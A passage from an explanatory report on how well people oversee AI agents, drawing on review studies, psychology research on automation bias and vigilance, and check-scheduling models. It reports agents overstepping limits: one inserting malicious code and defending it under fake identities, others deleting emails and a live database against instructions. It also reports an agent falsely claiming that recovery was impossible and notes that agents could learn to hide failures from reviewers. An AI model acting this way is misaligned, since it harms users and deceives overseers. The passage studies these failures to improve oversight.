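| An agent's own account | 4,751 | 1.7% |

The gap was widest among newcomers who had written none of the project's existing code. When newcomers used agents, projects merged their changes after an average of about four hours, and 87% of the merged changes had no recorded feedback from anyone else. When newcomers worked without agents, merging took almost four days on average, and 23% of the merged changes had no recorded feedback.

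These figures don't show that 79% of the changes went unread. The person who submitted a change may have checked the agent's work line by line, but the count excludes that person. That exclusion could also explain the tiny figure in the last row, because when an agent submits work from its own account, the person who assigned it counts as an outside reviewer. A maintainer can also read a change carefully and merge it without commenting. Gao and colleagues didn't measure code quality, and they suspect that people used agents for easier jobs, which would need less discussion.

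Other studies find much smaller differences. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, a 2026 study of pull requests, people took part in 42% of the reviews of agents' work and 47% of the reviews of human work. These figures include reviews that people did together with an automated reviewer, which were common for agents' work. People alone reviewed 8% of the agent-written changes that got any review, compared with 25% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues, who analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

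The differences may partly reflect what each study counts. Gao and colleagues include changes that nobody discussed, while the other two figures cover changes that were reviewed. An agent's work could be less likely to be reviewed and still take more rounds of review when it is.

Comparing agents' code with human code also doesn't show how review changes when agents increase the total amount of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company as the AI-written share of its pull requests grew to about 90%. The AI-written ones got about 9% more human comments than others and were no less likely to get a human review. But the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Automated review replaced some of the human review. An AI-written change could therefore get as much attention as a human-written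 one while both got less than they would have a year earlier.

The number of defects second readers find depends heavily on the share of changes they read, however skilled they are. If they find 39% of the silent defects in the changes they read, as the participants in the experiment did, they will find about 31% of all silent defects by reading 80% of changes, and about 8% by reading 21%.

### Longer looks at code with an AI label

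Reviewers might be more careful when they know that an AI wrote the code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this by tracking the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. The researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them, but people had written all the code before AI coding tools became common. The labels were rotated so that some participants saw a given passage with a label and others saw it without one.

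Participants looked at the labelled code for longer. The label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 seconds for a six-line passage and about 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line passage, but had little effect on very short ones. The distance their eyes jumped between stops stayed the same, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the code but didn't review it more thoroughly.

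That conclusion may be too pessimistic. Short jumps are a sign of detailed reading, but reading a passage twice at the same level of detail is also more thorough, in the ordinary sense, than reading it once. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more faults. They planted faults in their own files but chose not to measure how many of these people found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra seconds helped.

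The criteria reviewers used may matter more than the time they spent. Twenty of the 32 said the label didn't change their criteria. Among the rest, those who trusted AI more tended to focus on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less tended to focus on whether the logic was right. One engineer glanced at AI code to see whether it did something "absolutely stupid" and otherwise relied on the tests. That approach would catch a visible failure but none of the six silent defects above, which all passed their tests.

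### Messages that give too much away

Many people who use agents will read an email before it goes out, though most will never review code. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, studied how 300 adults in the United States judged messages written by an agent. Each participant got one of six situations, such as answering their mother's question about work or helping a friend apply for a job. They wrote their own message, then read an agent's version and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or thought both were good.

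The agent's version always revealed something sensitive. The agent's message to the mother included confidential company information, and its message to the friend included another candidate's traumatic experience. The researchers didn't mention privacy until people had chosen. The survey then listed the sensitive details, and people said how harmful it would be to share each one, so the researchers could judge every choice by that person's own standards.

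In their own messages, participants revealed an average of 15.7% of the details they later rated as harmful. With the agent's help, this rose to 38.4% if only those who preferred the agent's message would have sent it, and to 55.0% if those who thought both messages were good would also have sent it. The higher figure is probably closer to real use, where the agent's draft is already on the screen and sending it takes one click.

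Only 28.3% of participants noticed the leak and rejected the agent's message because of it. About 24% also preferred their own message, but mostly for other reasons, such as tone, so they prevented the leak by chance. Counting every rejection as a caught leak would have given a rate of 52%, nearly twice the share who actually noticed it.

Zhang and colleagues think that writing a message first may have made participants more alert than usual. On the other hand, participants may have rated a detail as more harmful because the survey had just described it as a privacy issue. The models that wrote the messages, such as GPT-3.5, are also long out of date, and the researchers deliberately picked cases in which the models leaked private information. The study therefore doesn't measure how often today's agents leak. But the readers' task hasn't changed much. They had a short, plain English text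 about a situation they understood, and most of them judged it on how well it read. Yet 63.7% of participants said they would rather review an agent's message than have it sent automatically.

### When a reviewer said no

In July 2026, human review stopped a harmful contribution from one of the most capable agents of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could solve a difficult security exercise, with open internet access and some of their safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, went outside the exercise and tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. When someone objected, the agent used fake identities to argue that the code was safe. The project's maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

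The person who objected had no formal role in the project. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the code and warned the maintainer. The replies made him doubt his judgment. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, asked an AI model to help evaluate it, and confirmed that he was right. He didn't know he was arguing with an agent. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters, in an interview that Carrier Management (2026) republished.

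The case shows that a person can catch a capable agent's harmful work even when the agent defends it, but not how often this happens. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. AISI calls the margin narrow in several of the incidents it found, because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

A reviewer could see the harmful code, but the pull request didn't list the fake accounts or the messages the agent had sent to real people. The institute's staff, who were responsible for the agent, weren't watching it live. They found out on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when a security alert flagged unusual network traffic.

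The Linux news site It's FOSS reports that an agent submitted an incorrect fix to the installer for Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. A maintainer saw a problem and objected, but the agent kept replying with more generated text until the maintainer gave in and merged the change. The team later reversed it, but two related changes had already gone out in a release.

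## Why attentive people miss errors

The Fedora maintainer saw a problem in the agent's fix and merged it anyway, but many of the people who let errors through in the earlier experiments never noticed a problem. Psychologists studied both kinds of failure in pilots, plant operators and radiologists decades before people began overseeing AI agents. Five of the causes they identified seem especially relevant to agents.

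| Cause | What happens | How it might look at the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The overseer follows a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it | The agent calls a test a duplicate. The developer can see a difference but assumes the agent knows better |
| Complacency | She checks less because the system is usually right | After 40 good fixes, she answers email while the agent works on the next one |
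| Habituation | A repeated prompt stops registering | She clicks "allow" without noticing that this command deletes a different folder |
| Low-prevalence effect | She looks for an error but misses it because that kind of error is rare | She skims a long diff for exposed passwords, has never found one, and stops too early |
| Skill loss | She can no longer judge work she used to do herself | After a year of leaving database changes to the agent, she doesn't realise that a command will freeze the orders table |

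Several of these causes can contribute to the same missed error, but they need different remedies. For example, a redesigned prompt might reduce habituation, but it wouldn't improve the developer's knowledge of databases.

### Trusting the machine too much

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave some participants in a simulated flight task a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Participants with the computer did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when completely reliable instruments contradicted it.

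Something similar happens with medical images. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes experiments in which people without medical training searched mammograms for cancers while a computer marked suspicious areas. Correct marks helped, but participants missed many more cancers when the computer marked the wrong area or didn't mark the cancer. In Kunar's own study, people missed fewer cancers overall if they searched each image before they saw the marks. This suggests that a machine's advice affects where people look as well as what they conclude.

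Knowing that a computer will check the image afterwards can also make people search less thoroughly. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which participants looked over less of the image when they expected the computer to mark it afterwards. This is closer to complacency, because the computer had not yet given them any advice. A developer who knows that an automated reviewer also checks her agent's commands might likewise check them less carefully.

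Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency arises when people have several tasks competing for their attention. Parasuraman had shown this in a 1993 experiment with Molloy and Singh. Participants carried out parts of a simulated flight by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures well whether or not the reliability varied.

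That is discouraging for the oversight of agents, because people usually give work to an agent so they can do something else in the meantime. Parasuraman and Manzey also found both problems in experts and beginners, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. This supports Laux and Ruschemeier's doubts about the EU AI Act, which relies partly on making overseers aware of the bias.

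### Prompts that people stop noticing, and warnings they heed

Complacency depends on trust in the system, but habituation is a response to the prompt itself, so a developer who distrusts her agent can still stop noticing a prompt that looks the same every time.

For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues recorded people's brain activity and eye movements while they viewed computer security warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week experiment, people who installed apps on their phones became less likely to heed warnings about the apps' permissions. The decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

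Anthropic's testers blocked commands less often as their sessions went on. Habituation could explain this, because by the fiftieth prompt they had seen the same kind of box many times. Complacency would produce the same drop, because they had also seen the agent propose many harmless commands.

However, people don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million security warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed during ordinary browsing. Users clicked through only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and phishing (imitating a trusted site to steal information), and about a quarter of Chrome's. These rates were far lower than many security experts expected, and they are good evidence that prompts can influence what people do outside a laboratory.

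Certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm a site's identity, were less effective. Users clicked through a third of them in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. One possible reason for the difference is that Firefox remembered by default which sites a user had accepted, while Chrome could show the same warning again on the next visit. Certificate warnings also often come from a badly configured site rather than an attack, so users have good reason to expect a false alarm.

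Agents' approval prompts resemble certificate warnings more than malware warnings. A malware warning appears when the browser has a reason to suspect that particular page, whereas an approval prompt usually appears because of the type of action, such as running a command, and most such actions are harmless. Users also lose little by leaving a suspicious page, but they hold up their own work by denying a command. The browser study makes it hard to argue that people inevitably ignore prompts, but it doesn't show how many users decided correctly, because some of those who turned back were avoiding a safe page.

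### Why people miss rare errors even when they look

In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searched images for a target. According to Kunar, they missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did.

Experts also miss more when there is less to find. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 specialist radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1% of the images the radiologists saw contained cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory, where half contained cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic.

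The clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways, and the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. But Evans and colleagues point out that people should, if anything, be more motivated when they believe they are examining real patients.

The effect can be much larger for the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game where players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Overseers of agents may likewise miss rare errors even if mistakes in general are common, since an agent might misunderstand something every day but expose a password once a year.

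Kunar reports evidence for two main explanations. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner, and they also need stronger evidence before they say they have found one. Some misses are slips in which people press the usual button too quickly, but people still miss rare targets more often when researchers exclude these slips. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce this effect. These included forcing people to respond more slowly, which didn't work, so haste doesn't fully explain the effect.

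It often makes sense to demand stronger evidence for a rare event. In a simple model, a reviewer gives each command a suspicion score. The scores for good and bad commands follow bell curves with the same spread, but bad commands score two standard deviations higher on average.

If half the commands are bad, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by stopping every command that scores above the midpoint between the average scores of good and bad commands. She then catches 84% of the bad commands and blocks 16% of the good ones. If only 1% are bad, the same rule blocks about 19 good commands for every bad one it catches. To make the fewest mistakes in that case, she has to raise her threshold so far that she catches only about 10% of the bad commands, even though she can tell good commands from bad ones as well as before.

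Minimizing the number of mistakes is the wrong goal if some mistakes are much worse than others. In this example, the original threshold is best again if missing a bad command does 99 times as much harm as blocking a good one, which is entirely plausible for a command that could erase a live database. But people can't easily adjust how they search to match the stakes. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this, and can't fix it by telling themselves that the rare target is important.

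### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that giving machines the routine work can leave people less able to handle the emergencies that remain their job. Operators of an industrial plant lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who spends years watching an automated process may become an inexperienced one. He takes over when something has gone wrong, which is when he needs more skill than usual.

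The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to step in doesn't have that time. A developer has the same problem if an agent stops halfway through converting the orders table and she has to work out which rows it has changed.

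Simply watching a machine is difficult. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for something that seldom happens. Even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Making operators write down readings didn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean.

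The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. According to The Decoder, 19 experienced doctors carried out the 1,443 examinations. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

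HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. The association with AI remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But this was a before-and-after comparison with one AI system, so other changes over those months could have contributed. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to the computer's help and searched less actively without it, which would be easier to reverse.

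### Whether people and AI do better together

If people reliably corrected a machine's mistakes and otherwise followed its advice, the two together would do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by combining the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving input from an AI.

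On average, people working with AI did considerably better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Results depended heavily on which party was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one set of experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

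| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Identifying fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That would explain both rows, though they haven't tested it directly.

Too much trust can't fully explain the second row. If participants had accepted every suggestion about the hotel reviews, they would have matched the AI's 73% accuracy. They scored 69%, so they must have rejected correct suggestions more often than they fixed wrong ones. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence that people struggle to tell good advice from bad than that they always defer to machines.

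The same research team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never measured how the AI did alone. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work.

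These averages suggest that having people review an agent's work won't necessarily improve the result. But most of the 2024 experiments asked people to choose among fixed options, whereas an overseer can let most of an agent's actions through and step in only occasionally. Average accuracy also gives no extra weight to preventing a disaster. And the participants generally lacked the kind of knowledge that the developer had about the lawyer's request.

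### How far this applies to agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this research to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." A person who delegates work gets less practice at it, so she becomes worse at spotting mistakes. She also has to follow more steps than she can keep in mind, and may take shortcuts, such as trusting a summary because it is well written.

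Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that if a company treats users' approvals as a sign of good work, it may train its agents to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users would then approve work more quickly, which would make their approvals an even less reliable training signal. An agent that learned which parts of its work people rarely inspect could also keep its failures there. They describe this feedback loop as potential and don't measure it in real agents.

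They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. This is a good answer for someone approving a stream of commands, but it is less convincing for someone reading the finished code, who judges a result much as a search user does. Reading code closely is also practice, so overseeing an agent may not erode every skill at the same rate.

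Three features of agents could make the older problems worse. One is the range of their work. An endoscopist performs the same procedure many times, while an agent might change tax code, reorganise a database and email an accountant in one afternoon. The developer may have lost her skill in one of these areas and never had any in another. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi mention experienced programmers who rely too heavily on an agent when working in an unfamiliar language.

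Agents also work quickly. Bainbridge argued that when a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly, and can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. This applies directly to watching an agent live. It is less of an obstacle when the agent must stop for approval, because an agent, unlike a chemical reaction, can wait, although a long queue of requests would bring back the time pressure.

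The third difference is that agents explain themselves fluently. A red box on a mammogram comes with no explanation, but an agent can answer an objection with a plausible argument. This led the student who spotted the malicious code from AISI's test to begin doubting himself. But explanations made no significant difference to performance in the 2024 meta-analysis, and in the 2026 one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Neither analysis isolated fluent but wrong explanations, which overseers have most reason to worry about.

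The earlier results for agents have more than one explanation. In the third Magentic-UI study, half the answers were wrong, so rarity can't explain why people missed errors. Most of Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands even early in a session, which habituation is unlikely to explain. The rarity of dangerous commands may have contributed, but Wolfe's participants missed only 30% of targets at a prevalence of 1%, so the testers' low stakes and the lack of any warning probably mattered too.

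### When skipping a check makes sense

Some misses may not be failures of attention at all. A developer has limited time, and reading every prompt carefully could cost her more than the harm it prevents. Ignoring the cost of wrongly blocked actions, a check is worth making if

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is bad, r is the chance that she catches it if she checks, L is the loss she would prevent, and c is the cost of checking.

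Suppose a careful check takes a reviewer one minute, one command in a thousand is bad, and she would catch 60% of the bad ones. The check is worthwhile only if a bad command would do more harm than losing about 1,670 minutes, or 28 hours, of her time. She should skip it for a command that could at worst delete a file she can restore in ten minutes, but make it for one that could erase customer records without a backup. Checking 400 prompts a day would take six hours and 40 minutes, so she couldn't check them all.

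This calculation can justify skipping some checks, but it is easy to get p wrong. If she has approved 500 commands and none caused any harm, the true rate of bad commands could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, a check is worthwhile if the potential loss is more than roughly four and a half hours. This estimate assumes that she would have noticed any harm, which is doubtful for an upload of customer data or a silent defect. If she checks less, she also finds fewer mistakes, which makes the agent appear safer.

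The average rate of bad commands can also mislead her, because one in a thousand overall might mean one in 50 among commands that change the live database and almost none among those that list files. The rate she sees could rise quickly if an attacker planted instructions for the agent and disguised the harmful step as a type of command that developers usually approve.

Finally, the person who saves time by skipping the check may not be the one who is harmed if the agent makes a mistake. If the agent exposes the addresses of 4,000 customers, most of the harm falls on those customers. Skipping the check may have been reasonable for the developer, especially if her employer rewards her for finishing quickly, but bad for everyone affected.

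## Whether a person who sees a problem can stop or correct it

An overseer who recognises a mistake still has to act on it in time, and her correction has to hold. These are the last two of the five links. She can intervene in four ways: veto an action before it runs, interrupt the agent while it is working, steer it without stopping it, or reverse something it has already done.

| | What the overseer needs |
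|---|---|
| Veto | The authority to refuse, and software that holds the action until she answers |
| Interruption | Enough time to notice the problem, and a stop control that works while the agent is busy |
| Steering | An agent that understands the correction and still follows it an hour later |
| Reversal | A copy of the earlier state, access to it, and the knowledge that it exists |

A person who spots a problem may not have the authority to act on it. The student who noticed the malicious code from AISI's test couldn't reject it himself, so he had to convince the project's maintainer to do so.

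The online shop's developer will often need more than one of the four. If she interrupts the conversion of the orders table, she has to reverse or complete the half-finished job. After vetoing the clean-up script, she has to steer the agent towards files that nobody needs.

### When a stop comes too late

Suppose the shop owes 4,000 customers a slightly larger refund, and the agent drafts an email to tell them. The draft promises each customer ten times the right amount. The developer approves it without noticing the error, and the agent sends 20 emails a second.

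| Time | What happens | Emails sent so far |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The agent asks for permission to send | 0 |
| 14:01:00 | The developer approves, and sending starts | 0 |
| 14:02:00 | She notices the wrong amounts and presses stop | 1,200 |
| 14:02:30 | The stop takes effect | 1,800 |
| 14:04:20 | Without a stop, the last email goes out | 4,000 |

A veto at 14:00 would have prevented all the damage. The stop spared 2,200 customers, and would have spared 600 more if it had worked immediately. At 14:05, even an immediate stop would have spared nobody. The developer could still send an apology to repair the damage, but could not undo it, because the customers had already read the promise.

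A person can interrupt an agent that is sending emails one by one, but a command that deletes a database can finish in under a second, too fast for anyone to stop. The developer can only veto the command beforehand or restore the data afterwards.

Most of agents' actions seem to be reversible. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified almost a million actions by customers' agents and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, one or two of every 200 actions would be irreversible on average, though these probably cluster in certain kinds of work. The figure is rough because Claude judged each action separately and could see little of the customer's wider system, including whether it had backups.

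### The researcher's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Her request ended "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that can run on a user's own computer and take instructions by chat. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

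Her real inbox was much larger. She said its size triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more text, and that her instruction got lost. The agent began deleting old messages in bulk. At 6:00 that evening Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it kept running commands. She ran to her Mac mini and killed all the processes there. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent had already deleted hundreds of emails.

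Yue recognised the problem within minutes and was authorised to stop the agent, but she had no stop control that worked from her phone.

Yue's request to wait for approval was only an instruction to the model, and her messages telling the agent to stop apparently were too. Release notes published shortly afterwards (OpenClaw, 2026) describe an expanded list of phrases that make the software itself halt the agent. The new phrases include "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", but they work only if they are the whole message. The notes don't mention Yue, but two of her four messages would now trigger a stop. "Stop don't do anything", which she sent at 6:02, isn't among the phrases they list, whereas a stop button wouldn't depend on wording.

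OpenClaw could also enforce approval. Its *Exec approvals* (2026), documentation from two days before Yue's post, describes a safeguard that runs a command only if the software's policy, a list of permitted commands and, optionally, the user all allow it. It is unclear whether Yue had turned on user approval. If it had covered the deletion commands, losing her instruction would have mattered much less, because the software would still have asked for her approval.

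Afterwards, the agent told Yue it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory to show her the plan and get explicit approval before acting. The rule may last longer than a chat message, but it is still an instruction and not a boundary that software enforces. Yan also draws this distinction from the case.

*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake." If compaction caused the failure, testing on an inbox too small to trigger it would not have revealed the problem. Yue wasn't certain of the full explanation. She had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find beforehand, but thought she might have missed one.

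One command in her screenshot moved old messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days. The damage may therefore have been fairly easy to reverse, even though the attempt to interrupt the agent failed.

### The Replit database

People use Replit to build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was nine days into a project when the agent deleted the project's live database. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

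The account by SaaStr shows that the "code and action freeze" described by Fortune (2025) was only an instruction, although the phrase suggests that something had locked the code. Lemkin's side had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit offered no way to enforce them. No software kept the agent's experiments away from live data either, because both used the same database. Lemkin's side hadn't realised that they shared it.

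The agent could therefore delete the data before anyone could veto it. The deletion could still be reversed, because Replit could rewind a database to any point within a certain window, according to Neon, whose technology Replit used for its databases. But the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked, as Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY quotes.

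Lemkin had the control he needed but nearly didn't use it, because the agent had falsely told him it didn't exist. He called the agent's statement a lie, but the agent may not have known the truth, since SaaStr also says it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollbacks. It may just have produced a plausible answer. Either way, an overseer should check the recovery options herself instead of asking the agent that caused the damage. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

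After the instruction failed, Replit restricted the agent's database access in software. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database. It works on a separate development database and can see live data only through a read-only copy. When the user publishes a new version of an app, Replit flags database changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and applies them only after approval.

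This design lets the user see what a change will do before approving it, which most approval prompts don't. But if a column has a new name and the user doesn't confirm that it was renamed, publishing deletes the data in it. If someone removes a live database by mistake, Replit can recover it for seven days and then deletes it permanently.

In both incidents, the instructions failed and the software controls worked, but only after the agent had done the damage. Incident reports like these can't show how often agents ignore instructions.

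### People and agents as a team

Experiments in which people work alongside agents are more encouraging about intervention, though the earlier ones used models that are now well out of date. In *CowPilot* (2025), people could pause a web-browsing agent, take over for a few steps and hand the task back. Person and agent together completed 95% of the tasks, the highest rate of any arrangement in the study, and people carried out only about 15% of the steps.

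*Collaborative Gym* (2024) compared agents that worked with people to fully autonomous ones. Users preferred the collaborative agents' results in 86% of travel-planning cases, 74% of data-analysis cases and 66% of cases of writing up related research. These percentages exclude cases in which the collaboration failed to deliver a result.

In a test with simulated users, the Magentic-UI agent's success rate on a set of difficult questions rose from about 30% to 52% when it could get help from the simulated user, a second model that had extra information about the tasks. This shows that well-informed help is valuable, but it doesn't show that a busy person would provide it.

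*Plan-Then-Execute* (He and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more cautious conclusion. The study gave 248 people an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment, and varied how much they took part in planning and execution. The agent worked well when it had a good plan and people stepped in where necessary during execution. But people tended to trust plans that merely seemed plausible. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people do steer at the planning stage, but being able to edit a plan helps only if the person can tell that it is bad.

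*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents, people and teams of both on 16 types of manipulative web design. Agents often failed to recognise the manipulation, and even when they recognised it, they tended to finish the task instead of protecting the user. Human oversight helped avoid more of the manipulation, but overseers had to work harder mentally and tended to focus on too little of what was happening.

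### How often to stop and check

Steering an agent works best before it has built much on a mistake, but frequent checks take time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for the schedule of checks that takes the least time overall.

They began by watching eight people use three commercial agents. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the work. Most followed the same cycle:

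1. Confirmation: they compared the result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnosis: if it looked wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. Correction: they told the agent what to change.
4. Redoing: they waited while the agent repeated the work from that step onwards.

People sometimes couldn't diagnose a problem even when they knew something was wrong. In three runs of a cooking game, participants saw an unexpected result but couldn't find the first mistake. The agent had kept acting after that mistake, and the participants had expected it to correct itself.

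Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a formula. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes at step j. If every step takes equally long, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = c + P(no mistake) × V(j) + Σ P(first mistake at m) × [(m − i) × d + f + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m − 1)]

Here c is the time a check takes, d is the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, f is the time to explain the correction, and r is the time the agent takes to redo one step. The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. V(k) is the shortest expected time from a verified step k to the end. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first mistake comes at step m is p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p). An algorithm starts at the last step, which always has a check, and works backwards to find the fastest schedule.

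To illustrate the trade-off with simpler arithmetic, suppose an agent at the online shop edits a product photo in 12 steps, each building on the last. A check takes 20 seconds, diagnosis 3 seconds per step, and redoing 20 seconds per step. The agent makes at most one mistake and gets that step right the second time. The table leaves out the time to explain the correction, which is the same under both schedules.

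| Where the mistake is | One check, after step 12 | Checks after steps 4, 8 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 266 s | 146 s |
| Step 6 | 198 s | 146 s |
| Step 11 | 113 s | 129 s |
| No mistake | 20 s | 60 s |

If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the developer checks only the finished photo, she checks it for 20 seconds, inspects two steps for 6 seconds, waits 220 seconds while the agent redoes 11 steps, and checks again for 20 seconds. With three checks, she finds the mistake after step 4, so the agent has to redo only three steps.

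If a mistake is equally likely to come at any step, the extra checks save 52 seconds on average in runs with a mistake and add 40 seconds in runs without one. They therefore save time overall only if more than about 43% of runs contain a mistake, which happens when the agent gets each step right less than about 95% of the time.

The full model gives a similar pattern, with better agents justifying fewer checks when only time is considered. For a 16-step task, the best schedule is to check almost every step if the agent gets 70% or fewer of its steps right, but only once, at the end, if it gets 99% right.

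Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played the cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average completion time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. Completion time fell by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late.

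Checking more often also made each check 38% shorter, because people had to think about only the most recent steps. This may be a better reason for intermediate checks than the half minute they saved.

The 13.54% saving is probably an overestimate for ordinary use. It appears to come entirely from pairs of trials in which the agent made a mistake, because each participant's one error-free trial had no counterpart. In runs without a mistake, extra checks only take time. The study also compared the schedule with just one alternative, a single check at the end. In simulations, the right number of checks at random points did almost as well as the model's schedule, so the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact placement.

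A more serious limitation is that the model assumes people always notice a mistake when they check, but the programmers who reviewed silent defects missed most of them. If the developer misses the mistake at step 2, the model treats the first four steps as correct, and she won't recheck them when she finds a problem later. An intermediate check could then make diagnosis harder.

The model also counts only time, so it assumes the agent can redo any step that goes wrong. For a very reliable agent, it might produce a schedule with a single check at the end, even if the third step sends 4,000 emails. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is, which seems clearly right for irreversible actions.

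### Approving more and interrupting more

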